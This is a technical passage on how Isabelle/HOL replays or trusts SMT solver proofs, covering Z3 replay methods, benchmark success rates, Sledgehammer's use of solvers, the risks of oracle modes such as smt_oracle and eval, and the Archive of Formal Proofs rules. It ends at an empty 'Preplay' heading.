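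**Skolem functions.** Existential quantifiers need more care. When Z3 processes ∃x. y < x, it introduces a new function f, a Skolem function, and continues with y < f y, in which f y stands for a suitable x. The two formulas are not equivalent for every f, because f y might happen to be smaller than y. They are only equisatisfiable: if one can be true, so can the other. Isabelle's logic does not have this relation, so Böhme used Hilbert's choice operator, written ε. The term εx. P x denotes some x with the property P, provided that one exists. Isabelle takes a definition of f as a hypothesis and proves

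{f = (λy. εx. y < x)} ⊢ (∃x. y < x) ⟷ y < f y,

which is an ordinary equivalence. Writing the ε-term everywhere in place of f would also work, but the formulas would grow exponentially. Once the replay reaches `False`, f occurs only in its own definition. Isabelle then replaces f by the right-hand side, which turns the hypothesis into t = t, and drops it.

**Simplifications and theory lemmas.** The rule `rewrite` covers every simplification that Z3 makes with its built-in laws, such as 0 + x = x and (P ⟶ Q) ⟷ (Q ∨ ¬P). The rule `th-lemma` covers consequences of a theory, such as the contradiction between 0 < x − 3y and x − 3y < 0. Neither rule identifies the law or theory Z3 used, so Isabelle has to try several procedures in turn.

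Böhme and Weber's first prototype relied on general methods such as `simp`, `blast`, `auto` and `metis` for many steps. These performed badly because a typical Z3 step has very large terms but needs only shallow reasoning. Avoiding the general methods made replay up to a thousand times faster. For example, to prove P ∧ Q ∧ R ⟷ Q ∧ P ∧ R, a dedicated procedure splits the left side into P, Q and R and joins them in the new order, without search.

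For `rewrite`, Isabelle now first looked for a match among more than 200 stored theorems that Böhme and Weber had collected. These settled 76% of the steps. If none matched, it tried the procedure for conjunctions and disjunctions, then propositional reasoning, linear arithmetic and finally quantifier elimination. It kept the theorems it proved this way in case a later step had the same form. It also replaced complicated subterms with variables before calling a procedure. For instance, replacing f(a + b) with v turns the contradiction between 0 < f(a + b) and f(a + b) < 0 into one between 0 < v and v < 0, which is easier to prove and reuse.

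When every attempt failed, the method stopped with an error. The message in the source code of Isabelle's *layered SMT setup, adapted SMT clients, added further tests* begins "Z3 found a proof, but proof reconstruction failed". It also includes the subgoal at fault and suggests that adding a rule to the stored theorems might solve the problem.

### Speed and success rates

Böhme first measured replay in 2009, using 100 unsatisfiable problems from each of five categories of the SMT-LIB benchmark library. Z3 solved 495 of the 500 within two minutes each. Isabelle replayed 300 of these proofs within five minutes each and timed out on 131. Another 37 failed because of bugs in the replay code and 27 because of bugs in Z3. On average, replay took between 6.5 and 558 times as long as Z3's search, depending on the category.

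A year later, Böhme and Weber tested their faster version on 1,273 proofs from twelve groups of SMT-LIB problems. Isabelle replayed 962 of them, about 75%, and timed out on 19%. The groups differed greatly, as this selection shows:

| Problems | Z3 proofs | Replayed | Median proof size | Median time, Z3 | Median time, Isabelle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers, arrays, functions, integers (two groups) | 379 | 377 | 4–5 KB | 0.03–0.04 s | 0.06 s |
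| Functions and linear real arithmetic | 100 | 100 | 699 KB | 0.06 s | 3.35 s |
| Functions and equality only | 87 | 73 | 4 MB | 0.87 s | 3.40 s |
| Linear integer arithmetic | 100 | 26 | 10 MB | 3.74 s | 45.27 s |
| Functions and integer differences | 55 | 8 | 2 MB | 0.30 s | 3.59 s |

Isabelle replayed almost all the small proofs in the first row, in a fraction of a second. It had the most trouble with large proofs that used a lot of integer arithmetic, where it had to search for many contradictions again. Half of the running time went into 15% of the proof steps.

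Böhme and Weber state in their paper's abstract that replay can be faster than Z3's own search. In the Isabelle figures, however, the median replay time is longer than Z3's in all twelve groups, and they conclude in their talk that replay is slower. The abstract's claim may refer to individual problems or to their version for the proof assistant HOL4.

Replay also tested Z3. One proof failed to replay at a step where Z3 had applied its transitivity rule to s = t and u = t to get s = u. The inference is correct, but the documentation describes the rule only for s = t and t = u, so a stored theorem of that form does not match the step. Other failures pointed to real errors in Z3, including a soundness bug. Blanchette and colleagues later found soundness bugs in Z3 and another solver, Yices, while preparing their first paper on SMT solvers in Sledgehammer.

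### Bit-vectors

Computers do arithmetic on words of fixed length, such as 32 or 64 bits, so addition can overflow. SMT solvers handle these words with a separate theory of bit-vectors. In 2011 Böhme, Anthony Fox, Thomas Sewell and Tjark Weber extended replay to this theory.

Only two of Z3's rules, `rewrite` and a bit-vector version of `th-lemma`, needed new treatment. The team added about 20 stored theorems, such as the commutativity of bitwise "and". They also used procedures that simplify a formula or reduce it to a propositional problem by splitting each word into its bits. This splitting, called bit-blasting, is reliable for small words but slow for complicated formulas.

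Böhme and colleagues ran Z3 on all 4,974 unsatisfiable bit-vector problems in SMT-LIB. Z3 produced 4,202 proofs, totaling 34.9 GB. The published figures are for HOL4, and the team describes Isabelle's as roughly similar. HOL4 checked 3,090 proofs (73.5%) and ran out of time or memory on about 10%. The remaining 16% ended in errors, which the team traced to unsound inferences, bugs in Z3's proof printing and gaps in their own code. Without Z3, HOL4's built-in bit-blasting procedure solved only 2,131 of the problems.

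Reusing theorems made a large difference. Across all the benchmarks, the HOL4 counterpart of Isabelle's proof replay had to justify more than 50 million theory lemmas, and it found a previously proved theorem that matched for 99.3% of them. Even so, a few difficult steps took much of the running time. In the category with the largest proofs, `rewrite` accounted for less than 1% of the inferences but almost 45% of the time.

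Much of this work repeated searches that Z3 had already carried out without recording the details. Z3's source code was closed at the time, so Böhme and colleagues could not change it. They asked its developers to split `rewrite` into simpler rules and to print a justification with each theory lemma. Such coarse steps remained a weakness of Z3's format. *Improving the SMT Proof Reconstruction Pipeline in Isabelle/HOL* (Lachnitt, Fleury and colleagues, 2025) instead works with proofs in Alethe, a format from outside Z3.

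### SMT solvers in Sledgehammer

By 2010 `smt` could prove goals that were out of reach for Isabelle's other methods. Blanchette and colleagues give the example of a sequence of integers in which each term is obtained by taking the absolute value of the previous term and subtracting the term before that. SMT solvers prove almost instantly that any such sequence repeats after nine steps, and replay takes a few seconds, while Isabelle's own arithmetic procedure needs several minutes.

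Yet hardly anyone seemed to use the method. Blanchette and colleagues counted proof method calls in the 2010 and early 2011 entries of the Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP), the refereed public library of Isabelle developments. They found 7,958 calls to the simplifier, 928 to Isabelle's tableau prover, 219 to `metis` and none to `smt`. Sledgehammer had generated virtually all the `metis` calls, whereas users of `smt` had to guess that a goal suited an SMT solver and then find the necessary facts by hand.

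Blanchette, Böhme and Paulson connected Sledgehammer's fact filter to the translation in `smt` and ran the SMT solvers Z3, CVC3 and Yices alongside the ATPs. They changed the filter to ignore symbols that the solver already interprets, because a fact such as 1 + 1 = 2 can help an ATP but only takes up space in a problem for a solver with built-in arithmetic.

The first results were disappointing. Until then `smt` had dealt with a handful of chosen facts, but Sledgehammer sent hundreds. Making copies of polymorphic facts produced thousands of formulas, so Blanchette and colleagues limited Isabelle to fewer rounds of copying. Z3 often ran out of memory or crashed. Its developers traced the crashes to the code that generates proofs, which few people had tested because it is off by default. Sledgehammer also began to retry failed calls with half as many facts, which greatly raised the success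 rate. Later it split the time among calls with fewer and fewer facts even when no error had occurred. With a limit of 30 seconds, Z3 had 15 seconds for 350 facts, then 7.5 seconds for 175, and so on.

When a solver succeeded, Sledgehammer collected the facts from its proof and tried `metis` with them for a few seconds. If that worked, Sledgehammer gave the user a `metis` call. Otherwise, it gave the user an `smt` call with the same facts. The `smt` call always started a new Z3 run and replayed the resulting proof, even if CVC3 or Yices had solved the goal, because Isabelle could not replay those solvers' proofs. Sledgehammer used their answers only to select facts, as it did with answers from the ATPs. It also tried `smt` with the facts from an ATP's proof when `metis` took too long.

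One early success came from the Isabelle mailing list. A new user had defined a small language of numbers with a constant `Z` and the operations `Succ` and `Pred`, together with a relation `step` for evaluating its expressions. He could not prove that an expression `m` must be `Z` if `Pred Z` evaluates to `m` in one step. Tobias Nipkow wrote a proof of several lines, which distinguished the possible cases, and then tried the development version of Sledgehammer. Z3 found a proof that fitted on one line:

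```
by (smt arith.simps(2,4,5,8) step.simps)
```

The proof uses no arithmetic at all. The ATPs had failed to find it within 30 seconds because they received too many irrelevant facts.

### What the solvers added

For the 2013 version of their paper, Blanchette and colleagues enlarged the Judgement Day benchmark to ten theories with 1,873 goals and chose the additions partly for their arithmetic. Each prover had 30 seconds. About 40% of the goals were trivial, meaning that a standard Isabelle method could prove them without any arguments.

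| | ATPs only | SMT solvers only | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All goals | 54.2% | 54.3% | 60.1% |
| Nontrivial goals | 39.2% | 38.1% | 44.7% |

The two kinds of prover were thus about equally strong, and each solved goals that the other could not. In the first evaluation, two years earlier, Z3 had beaten the ATPs by a wide margin. Blanchette and colleagues attribute part of that lead to handicaps for the ATPs. About 5% of the ATPs' proofs at that time were unsound because of missing types, and Sledgehammer tried only `metis` to rebuild ATP proofs. Once Sledgehammer used sound translations and `smt` as a fallback, the share of ATP proofs it could rebuild rose from 88.8% to 97.7%, close to the 98.6% for SMT solvers.

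Arithmetic reasoning contributed little to Z3's success. Only 13.2% of Z3's successful proofs used an arithmetic procedure, and `metis` could prove 78.8% of the same goals from the facts that Z3 had used. When the team hid the meaning of the arithmetic symbols from the solvers, so that + and ≤ were ordinary functions with library facts about them, the overall success rate fell by 2.7 percentage points. On one theory, about quantifier elimination, it rose by six points. The small role of arithmetic also helps to explain why replay failed much less often here than on the SMT-LIB benchmarks, where long stretches of arithmetic were the main cause of timeouts.

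### Needing Z3 to check a proof

A `metis` call runs entirely inside Isabelle, but an `smt` call in a theory file starts Z3 whenever someone checks the file. The kernel does not trust Z3, but the proof still fails if Z3 is missing, crashes or does not find a proof in time. A different version of Z3 may find a different proof, or print its proofs in a slightly different format that Isabelle's parser cannot read. Blanchette and colleagues report that new releases often brought minor incompatibilities.

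Z3 also required a licence for commercial use, so Isabelle included the program but disabled it until users confirmed noncommercial use. The team also ran Z3 on a server in Munich, which was convenient for finding proofs but depended on the server and the user's internet connection. These were reasons for Sledgehammer to use `metis` instead where possible.

Böhme's method partly solved this problem with stored certificates. Isabelle can save Z3's proof in a file next to the theory. Later runs of `smt` replay the proof from this file without starting Z3, so colleagues without the solver can still check the theory. The file needs no more trust than Z3 itself. If someone altered a line, such as the equivalence in line 3 of the small integer proof, the replay would fail at that line, as it would for a bug in the solver.

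A stored certificate avoids the search for a proof, but Isabelle still has to replay every step, which can take longer than Z3 took to find the proof. If a change to the theory alters the problem sent to Z3, someone with a working copy of the solver has to generate the certificate again.

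## Settings that accept a solver's answer without replay

Replaying a solver's proof can take longer than finding it, and Isabelle can replay a proof only if the solver prints one in a format that Isabelle reads. Users can instead have Isabelle accept the solver's answer without replay. Several settings allow this, and they differ in which programs a reader must trust and in the tag that the kernel leaves on the theorem.

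### The smt_oracle setting

In Isabelle's development sources of October 2026, *Theory SMT* (Boehme and Blanchette) sets the `smt` method's `smt_oracle` setting to `false`, so the method replays proofs unless someone changes the setting. Readers of the code can easily think otherwise, because the comment just before that line describes solvers as in general "fully trusted without additional checks", and *HOL/Tools/SMT/smt_config.ML* (Boehme 2025) gives the setting an initial value of `true`, which the line overrides.

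The integer lemma from the previous section can show the effect of turning the setting on:

```
declare [[smt_oracle]]

lemma double_gap:
  "x < y ⟹ 2 * x + 1 < 2 * y" for x y :: int
  by smt

thm_oracles double_gap
```

Isabelle still negates the goal, prepares the formulas and runs Z3. But if Z3 returns "unsat", Isabelle ignores the rest of the output and calls an oracle to finish the proof. It registers one oracle per solver, named after the solver, so `thm_oracles` lists `z3` for this lemma.

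The oracle's definition is surprisingly blunt. In Boehme, in *HOL/Tools/SMT/smt_solver.ML*, the function behind it ignores its input and always returns the proposition `False`. A replayed proof of this lemma ends with the theorem

{x < y, ¬(2x + 1 < 2y)} ⊢ False,

whereas the oracle produces

⊢ False.

Anything follows from a theorem that states `False`, so Isabelle's code must use it only to prove the current goal. The `smt` method does this correctly. It has already turned the goal into a proof by contradiction, and it immediately uses the theorem to close that one subgoal. However, when Isabelle records the proposition that the oracle asserted, the entry in `thm_oracles` shows `False` for every goal, so a reader cannot tell from it which problem Z3 solved.

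Oracle mode also removes a safeguard against translation errors. After a replay, Isabelle compares the hypotheses of the final theorem with the assertions it sent to Z3, but it can't do this in oracle mode because the oracle's theorem has no hypotheses.

The text `by smt` looks the same in both modes. A `declare` near the top of a theory affects all later `smt` calls in the file, and theories that import the file can inherit the setting. Writing `using [[smt_oracle]]` inside a proof limits the setting to that proof. The command `smt_status` shows which mode applies at a given point by printing "With proofs: true" or "With proofs: false".

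The proof assistant HOL4 makes the choice easier to see by providing a separate tactic for each option. `Z3_TAC` replays Z3's proof, while `Z3_ORACLE_TAC` accepts Z3's answer without replay and tags the theorem with `HolSmtLib`. Later theorems inherit the tag, as in Isabelle, but in HOL4 a text search for `Z3_ORACLE_TAC` also finds where the proof relied on that answer.

### Solvers that have no replay

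Isabelle can replay proofs from only some of the solvers it supports. *HOL/Tools/SMT/smt_systems.ML* (Boehme 2025) provides replay for Z3, veriT and a proof-producing configuration of cvc5. It provides none for the older solver CVC4, the ordinary configuration of cvc5, two configurations in which Vampire reads SMT-LIB, or a dummy solver that developers use to generate problem files.

If a solver without proof reconstruction returns "unsat" while `smt_oracle` is off, the `smt` method stops with an error. The message begins "No proof reconstruction for solver" and includes a suggestion to declare `smt_oracle`. With the option on, `smt` produces a theorem from the same solver result.

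Isabelle has two configurations of cvc5 because the solver needs different options when it has to print a proof. The call `by (smt (cvc5))` selects the proof-producing one, which Isabelle registers as `cvc5_proof`. In oracle mode, the resulting theorem therefore has the tag `cvc5_proof`, even though Isabelle has not checked any proof.

Replay for cvc5 was also slow to become usable. In an exchange in *Architecture problem* (Paulson, 2025), Jasmin Blanchette tried `smt (cvc5)` on the lemma a = b ⟹ f a = f b in a development version from October 2025. The call failed because the solver rejected the proof-printing option as experimental. Turning on `smt_oracle` alone would probably not have helped, since Isabelle would have passed the same option. Blanchette would also have had to select the ordinary configuration of cvc5.

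Some features are available only in oracle mode. The `z3_extensions` setting makes Isabelle translate division, remainders, datatypes and records into Z3's own versions of them, so Z3 can use its built-in procedures. Boehme and Blanchette note that the setting works only when Isabelle does not have to replay the proof.

### Sledgehammer as an oracle

The word "oracle" can be confusing in writing about Sledgehammer, because people also use it for a prover that only supplies hints. Paulson (2022), in *Sledgehammer*, recalls that the original version used the external prover "merely to check that a proof existed and from which specific facts". A prover used this way is not an oracle in Isabelle's sense, because `metis` then proves the goal through the kernel and the theorem gets no oracle tag.

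Isabelle cannot replay CVC4's proofs, but CVC4 can print an unsat core, a list of the assertions it needed to reach a contradiction. Sledgehammer reads the names of the useful facts from that list and tries to prove the goal with an Isabelle method. If a user instead selects CVC4 for the `smt` method and turns on `smt_oracle`, CVC4's answer becomes the only justification for the theorem.

Sledgehammer also has a version that acts as an oracle in Isabelle's sense. Normally it prints proof text for a person to insert, which is no use to a program that needs to prove a goal by itself. A change called *adding files to use sledgehammer as a tactic for non-interactive use* therefore wrapped it in two tactics, which Blanchette (2010), in *HOL/TPTP/sledgehammer_tactics.ML*, later revised:

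- `sledgehammer_with_metis_tac` runs an ATP, extracts the facts from its proof and calls `metis` with them.
- `sledgehammer_as_oracle_tac` runs an ATP and accepts the goal if the ATP succeeds.

In the original version, both gave the ATP a time limit of one year, effectively no limit. The oracle version appears to close the goal with the same routine as `sorry`. If so, the theorem is tagged `skip_proof`, which doesn't show that an ATP had found a proof.

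Its main use has been in experiments with Mirabelle, a program that runs Isabelle's proof tools on the goals in existing theories and logs the results. Mirabelle first runs Sledgehammer on a goal, then tests whether a chosen method can prove the goal from the facts Sledgehammer found. In an older version of Mirabelle, this method could be `metis` with different amounts of type information, `smt`, or an option named `sledgehammer_tac`. The `sledgehammer_tac` option called the oracle tactic with E, then with Vampire if E failed, and gave each prover only the facts already found.

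Mirabelle added successes of all these methods to the same counters. A `metis` success meant that Isabelle could rebuild the proof, but a `sledgehammer_tac` success meant only that E or Vampire could prove the goal again from fewer facts, so an unsound translation could affect both runs. These experiments did not put unchecked theorems into a library, because Mirabelle only recorded whether the method worked. But to interpret a success rate from such an experiment, readers need to know which method the researchers chose.

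### Floating-point arithmetic

SMT solvers have specialised procedures for floating-point numbers whose proofs Isabelle cannot replay. *Oracle Integration of Floating-Point Solvers with Isabelle* (Torstensson and Weber, 2022) connects Isabelle to these procedures only as an oracle.

An IEEE 754 floating-point number consists of a sign bit, an exponent and a fraction. The AFP has had a formal theory of these numbers for years, but Sledgehammer sent their operations to solvers as functions with no built-in meaning. A solver could prove something about floating-point addition only if Sledgehammer also sent the right library facts. Torstensson and Weber translated the types and operations into their SMT-LIB counterparts so that solvers could calculate with them. In an evaluation on a small set of floating-point goals, the translation made Sledgehammer considerably more successful, including on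 nontrivial goals.

Much of the translation replaces Isabelle operations and comparisons with their SMT-LIB equivalents, so `fadd` becomes `fp.add`. Where Isabelle uses the standard's default rounding, the translation adds an explicit rounding mode, because SMT-LIB requires one for every operation that rounds. The translation only handles types with fixed sizes, so it doesn't help with lemmas about floating-point numbers of arbitrary size.

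The two theories also disagree about the value NaN, "not a number", which operations return when there is no meaningful result. In Isabelle, a floating-point number is a triple of bit strings, and every triple with an exponent of all ones and a nonzero fraction counts as a NaN. Single precision has 2 × (2²³ − 1) = 16,777,214 such triples, and Isabelle treats them all as different. SMT-LIB has exactly one NaN. Consider this goal:

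```
is_nan x ⟹ is_nan y ⟹ x = y      for x y :: "(8, 23) float"
```

The claim that any two NaNs `x` and `y` are equal is false in Isabelle, since their fractions can differ. But under a direct translation, a solver would correctly report that the negated goal is unsatisfiable, because SMT-LIB has only one NaN. An oracle that accepted this answer would return a false theorem. Isabelle could also prove through its kernel that two particular NaNs are different, and `False` would follow. Torstensson and Weber point out this mismatch and discuss what it means for the soundness of their translation. As far as they can tell, neither theory violates the floating-point standard. SMT-LIB describes floating-point data more abstractly than Isabelle, which describes their representation in bits.

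While working on the translation, Torstensson and Weber also found and corrected an error in Isabelle's definition of the floating-point remainder, `frem`. A wrong library definition usually affects only people who assume it matches its name, but with an oracle it can also lead to a contradiction. SMT-LIB defines the remainder correctly, so a solver could have proved a property of the correct function, and Isabelle would have accepted it for the faulty one, even though the kernel might have been able to prove the opposite.

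### The eval method

Oracles do not have to involve external solvers. The method `eval` proves a goal by running it as a program:

```
lemma "sum_list [1..100] = (5050::int)"
  by eval
```

Isabelle's code generator turns the equations for `sum_list` and the other functions into an ML program. Poly/ML compiles and runs it. If the result is true, an oracle named `holds_by_evaluation` returns the goal as a theorem. For a long calculation, this can be much faster than having the kernel rewrite the expression step by step.

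The equations themselves are theorems, but using `eval` means trusting the code generator and the special instructions that replace a function in the logic with an existing ML function. For example, Isabelle normally maps its integers to Poly/ML's own large integers, and the kernel does not check that addition means the same for both.

Poly/ML is already part of the trusted computing base, but `eval` can depend on parts of it that the kernel hardly uses. Makarius (2026), in *All posts by Makarius*, lists a Poly/ML fix in the fourth release candidate of Isabelle2025-1, from December 2025. The fix was for a "serious problem" with the right-shift operation on large integers, which divides a number by a power of two, and Makarius notes that it is relevant to generated code. The developers added redundant checks that the operation now worked, and removed them before the final release. An `eval`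 proof that used the faulty operation could have accepted a wrong result.

Users who want to avoid the oracle can use `code_simp`, which works from the same equations but performs every step through the kernel. It is much slower on large calculations.

### What an oracle proof relies on

With `smt_oracle` on, an error anywhere between the goal and the solver's answer can produce a false theorem. Replay would normally fail on such an error.

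Isabelle prepares a problem for the solver in two stages, then writes it out in SMT-LIB. In oracle mode, the kernel still checks the first stage, which works on theorems, but not the second stage or the SMT-LIB output. It also cannot check that an SMT-LIB symbol means the same as the Isabelle constant it stands for.

Isabelle and SMT-LIB define integer division differently for negative divisors. Isabelle rounds the quotient down, so 7 div (−2) is −4. SMT-LIB requires a nonnegative remainder, and since 7 = (−2) × (−3) + 1, the quotient is −3. If Isabelle translated its `div` directly to SMT-LIB's `div`, a solver could prove that 7 div (−2) = −3.

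Isabelle's `div` and Z3's division can differ when the divisor is negative. Isabelle handles this with an intermediate function, `z3div`, defined to behave like Z3's division. Boehme and Blanchette prove a theorem that expresses `div` in terms of `z3div`. The two functions agree when the divisor is positive. When it is negative, `div` equals `z3div` applied to the negated dividend and divisor, so `z3div` always receives a positive divisor.

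For 7 div (−2), this gives `z3div (−7) 2`, which is −4 in both systems. The theorem treats zero separately because Isabelle defines k div 0 as 0, while SMT-LIB leaves the result open. The kernel has checked the theorem, so using the oracle with `z3_extensions` on requires trusting only that `z3div` matches Z3's division for nonzero divisors. Torstensson and Weber could not reconcile the two kinds of NaN in the same way because the types have different numbers of elements.

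Earlier replay work found soundness bugs in Z3 and Yices, and some of Z3's bit-vector proofs contained unsound steps. Researchers also look for such bugs by fuzzing, or running solvers on large numbers of machine-generated formulas. A fuzzer can compare the answers of two solvers, or it can build formulas whose answers are known in advance, for instance by combining two unsatisfiable formulas into a new one. These methods have found wrong answers in widely used solvers, including Z3 and CVC4. Counts of soundness bugs usually include both wrong "sat" and wrong "unsat" answers, but only a wrong "unsat" can produce a false theorem in Isabelle, because a wrong "sat" just makes the proof attempt fail.

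The solver's version also matters. Makarius notes that the third release candidate of Isabelle2026 has updated program files for Z3 4.4.0, a version from 2015. Keeping an old version is reasonable if Isabelle replays the solver's proofs, because the solver's bugs then cannot produce false theorems and its output format stays the same. With `smt_oracle` on, users trust a solver that lacks more than ten years of bug fixes.

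In oracle mode, Isabelle accepts a result from Z3 or cvc5 if the first line of output begins with "unsat", ignoring blank lines and certain error messages. It ignores these errors because CVC4 can print a harmless one about a missing command on problems with bit-vectors. Isabelle finds each solver through an environment variable, such as `Z3_SOLVER`. If that variable pointed to a two-line shell script that prints "unsat", the `smt` method would prove every goal it received, including `False`. With replay on, the method would fail because the script prints no proof.

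Stored certificates have the same weakness. Replay would catch a false step in a certificate file, but in oracle mode Isabelle only checks for "unsat", so anyone who can edit the file can make Isabelle accept any problem in it as solved.

Running several solvers on the same problem gives some protection against a bug in one of them, but not against an encoding error, because all the solvers receive the same wrong formula. Two correct solvers would therefore give the same answer on the NaN goal.

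Erkok announced ismt, an early package from the company Galois that connected Isabelle to the solver Yices as an oracle. Erkok warned that the package might contain logical errors that Isabelle would not catch, and told people to use it at their own risk.

### Speed against trust

Users usually accept these risks for speed. In the Isabelle Cookbook, a programming guide, the recipe *Writing an Oracle* is jokingly addressed to readers who want a fast new decision procedure and "do not care whether it is sound". Users sometimes do want this, for example while they are still looking for the right form of a lemma. They may change it twenty times in an hour, and most of those versions will never be part of the finished theory, so it makes sense to check them quickly and leave replay for the end.

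Replay can also be too slow or unreliable to use. In Böhme and Weber's experiment, Isabelle could replay only about a quarter of Z3's proofs in linear integer arithmetic. With Z3 as an oracle, Isabelle would have accepted all of those theorems. Replay was not available for floating-point problems, so users had to either trust an oracle or write the proof manually.

Supporters of oracles can also argue that solver bugs are rare and mostly affect unusual formulas. An engineer usually has independent reasons to believe a lemma before asking a solver to prove it, and a faulty "unsat" does little harm if the lemma is true. These arguments are less reassuring when a program generates the goals, because it may submit many false ones and keep whatever Isabelle accepts.

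The standard reply is that a proof assistant loses its purpose if it accepts unchecked results. Fleury and Schurr, in *Reconstructing veriT Proofs in Isabelle/HOL*, state that an automatically found proof must be verified inside the proof assistant to keep the result trustworthy. If the solver wrongly answers "unsat" even once, later proofs may use the resulting lemma to derive anything. The tag shows only which theorems depend on the oracle, not whether the oracle was right.

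The same concern applies when a solver prints a proof but the checker accepts parts of it without checking them. cvc5 simplifies formulas with a long list of rewrite rules, and an earlier system recorded their use without verifying the rules. Lachnitt, Fleury and colleagues (2024) built IsaRare, a tool that turns each rule into an Isabelle lemma, which someone can then prove. They argue that one incorrect rule could endanger the whole proof system.

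Much of the disagreement goes away if users treat an oracle as temporary. They can write a theory with `smt_oracle` on, then turn it off and rerun everything. But they may discover only then that some replays fail or take too long, and have to find different proofs for lemmas on which much of the theory already depends.

### Rules of the Archive of Formal Proofs

The Archive of Formal Proofs does not accept proofs that rely on a solver's answer without replay. The mandatory rules on its *Entry Submission* page forbid `sorry`, `sledgehammer` and `smt_oracle`. The ban on `sledgehammer` is unrelated to trust, because the command only prints suggestions, and authors can replace it with the proof it found. An automatic style checker looks for most violations when authors submit their work. The rules do not mention `eval`, although it also creates theorems through an oracle.

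The ban on `smt_oracle` does not cover ordinary `smt` calls, but the names are similar enough to mislead people. Rodríguez Caballero asked the Isabelle mailing list whether the ban meant that authors could not write `by smt`. Peter Lammich answered that they could still use it, because `smt` replays the proof in the kernel.

Until October 2017, the AFP's rules banned `smt` itself because it depended on "external tools that are not under our control" and might stop working. The concern was maintenance, since the AFP's maintainers would have to repair any proof that a new version of Z3 broke.

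The old rule was inconvenient for Sledgehammer users, because the tool often suggested `smt` calls. When Jasim asked how to prevent this, Blanchette recommended the Sledgehammer option `smt_proofs = false`, which stops it from suggesting `smt` at all. Despite its name, the option does not tell Isabelle to accept results without proofs. The similar-looking `z3_proofs=false`, which appears in the examples for Isabelle's first version of the `smt` method, did make Isabelle work without Z3's proofs.

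Gerwin Klein, who removed the ban, explained in Rodríguez Caballero's thread that Isabelle code outside the AFP had long used `smt` with very few failures. The developers had also begun to change Z3 versions less often. The AFP's experience since the ban ended had been similar, and Klein thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

Paulson wrote in the same discussion that he still tends to remove `smt` calls from his proofs, though he finds it a chore. He uses the working call to find which lemma instances it needs, for example by replacing `lemma_1` with `lemma_1 [of a b]`, where `a` and `b` are constants from the goal. If the call still succeeds, he adds the instance to the goal's assumptions and runs Sledgehammer again, which may then find a better proof.

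## Why reconstruction fails, and how often

An external prover can find a correct proof that Isabelle then fails to rebuild. The user then knows that the goal is probably provable and which facts were useful, but does not have a theorem. A success rate for Sledgehammer can therefore count either all goals for which an external prover reported a proof or only those that Isabelle went on to prove itself.

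### The Judgement Day study

Böhme and Nipkow measured both rates in *Sledgehammer: Judgement Day* (2010). They used seven theories from the Isabelle distribution and the AFP, all written without Sledgehammer, on subjects such as Arrow's impossibility theorem, the Needham-Schroeder security protocol and the fundamental theorem of algebra. They tested every goal that arose in these theories, 1,240 in all, whereas Meng and Paulson had picked their test goals by hand to tune the tool. The 1,240 included 72 goals that need induction, which the ATPs could not prove in the form they received.

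E, SPASS and Vampire each had up to 120 seconds per goal. When an ATP found a proof, `metis` had 30 seconds to prove the goal from the facts the ATP had used. Isabelle reruns such calls whenever someone edits the text around them, and Böhme and Nipkow judged 30 seconds to be the most users would tolerate. The table gives the results as percentages of all goals.

| Prover | All theories: ATP proof | All theories: `metis` proof | Needham-Schroeder: ATP proof | Needham-Schroeder: `metis` proof |
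|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 45 | 41 | 58 | 40 |
| SPASS | 42 | 38 | 41 | 41 |
| Vampire | 49 | 44 | 52 | 46 |
| All three | 54 | 48 | 65 | 56 |

On average, `metis` failed to reconstruct around a tenth of each ATP's proofs, but the failure rate varied. In the Needham-Schroeder theory, it failed on 30% of E's proofs and hardly any of SPASS's.

Running several ATPs helped with reconstruction as well as with the search. For 121 goals, `metis` failed on at least one ATP's proof, but for 46 of these it succeeded with the facts from another ATP. The remaining 75 goals, about 6% of the benchmark, had an external proof but no Isabelle proof. (Paulson and Blanchette's figure of 52% for the same benchmark appears to come from a slightly later version of Sledgehammer.)

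Isabelle's standard methods could prove 53% of the goals without any extra facts, and the ATPs did especially well on these easy goals. Böhme and Nipkow estimate that Sledgehammer proved only about 34% of the others.

### Timeouts and type errors

Böhme and Nipkow also examined the 145 failed `metis` calls individually to find out what had gone wrong.

| ATP | Failed `metis` calls | Metis ran out of time | ATP's proof mixed types | Metis's own proof mixed types |
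|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 47 | 34% | 51% | 15% |
| SPASS | 42 | 79% | 9% | 12% |
| Vampire | 56 | 84% | 5% | 11% |
| Together | 145 | 66% | 21% | 13% |

The classification is approximate. If `metis` stops with a type error, the ATP's proof may have mixed types, or that proof may have been correct and Metis found a bad one of its own.

Most failures were timeouts. As Blanchette (2025) explains in *Hammering Away*, the Sledgehammer manual, Metis's search is complete for first-order logic with equality, so it should eventually find any proof that E, SPASS or Vampire finds. In practice, it can take far too long. When Böhme and Nipkow doubled the limit to 60 seconds, only 20% of the timeouts disappeared. Successful calls took 0.2 seconds on average, so a call that had not finished after a few seconds was unlikely to finish.

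The type errors came from the lighter translations Sledgehammer used at the time. A fully typed translation avoided most of them but lowered the ATPs' success rate by around 10%. Böhme and Nipkow also tried using full types only in `metis`, after the normal call had failed. This fixed 6 of the 18 calls in which Metis had found a badly typed proof and 5 of the 96 that had timed out.

Sledgehammer has since switched to sound translations, and Paulson wrote in 2022 that the unsoundness was "completely gone". This is true of the problems Sledgehammer sends to external provers by default. But `metis` still starts with an unsound translation, and tries a fully typed one if that fails.

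Reconstruction can fail even when the translation is sound, because some of the lighter sound translations differ from the one `metis` uses and allow an ATP to find a proof that `metis` cannot repeat. In rare cases `metis` then fails quickly, and Sledgehammer prints "One-line proof reconstruction failed". Blanchette suggests retrying with the option `strict`, which removes this mismatch but makes the problems somewhat more cluttered.

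### Reasoning that metis lacks

More time does not help if the external proof used a kind of reasoning that Metis lacks. For example, an SMT solver can prove the integer lemma x < y ⟹ 2x + 1 < 2y without any library facts. `metis` would then receive an empty list of facts and fail, whereas Isabelle's `linarith` can prove the lemma.

Functions cause a similar problem. The principle of extensionality states that two functions are equal if they give the same result for every argument:

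(∀x. f x = g x) ⟶ f = g.

Functional extensionality is an axiom named `ext` in Isabelle. Metis does not use it unless it is among the listed facts, because it makes the search larger. Zipperposition, an ATP for higher-order logic, has extensionality built in, so its proofs do not mention `ext`. A `metis` call with the facts from such a proof may therefore lack an axiom it needs. *Exploiting Instantiations from Paramodulation Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (Bartl, Blanchette and Nipkow, 2025) describes a remedy included in Isabelle2025, where Sledgehammer tries a few more `metis` calls with `ext` added if all other methods fail.

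An `smt` call can fail because of a single coarse step in the solver's certificate, such as Z3's `rewrite` or `th-lemma`. The Alethe format records more detail. Both veriT and cvc5 can produce it, the latter through the work of Lachnitt, Fleury and colleagues (2025).

### Preplay

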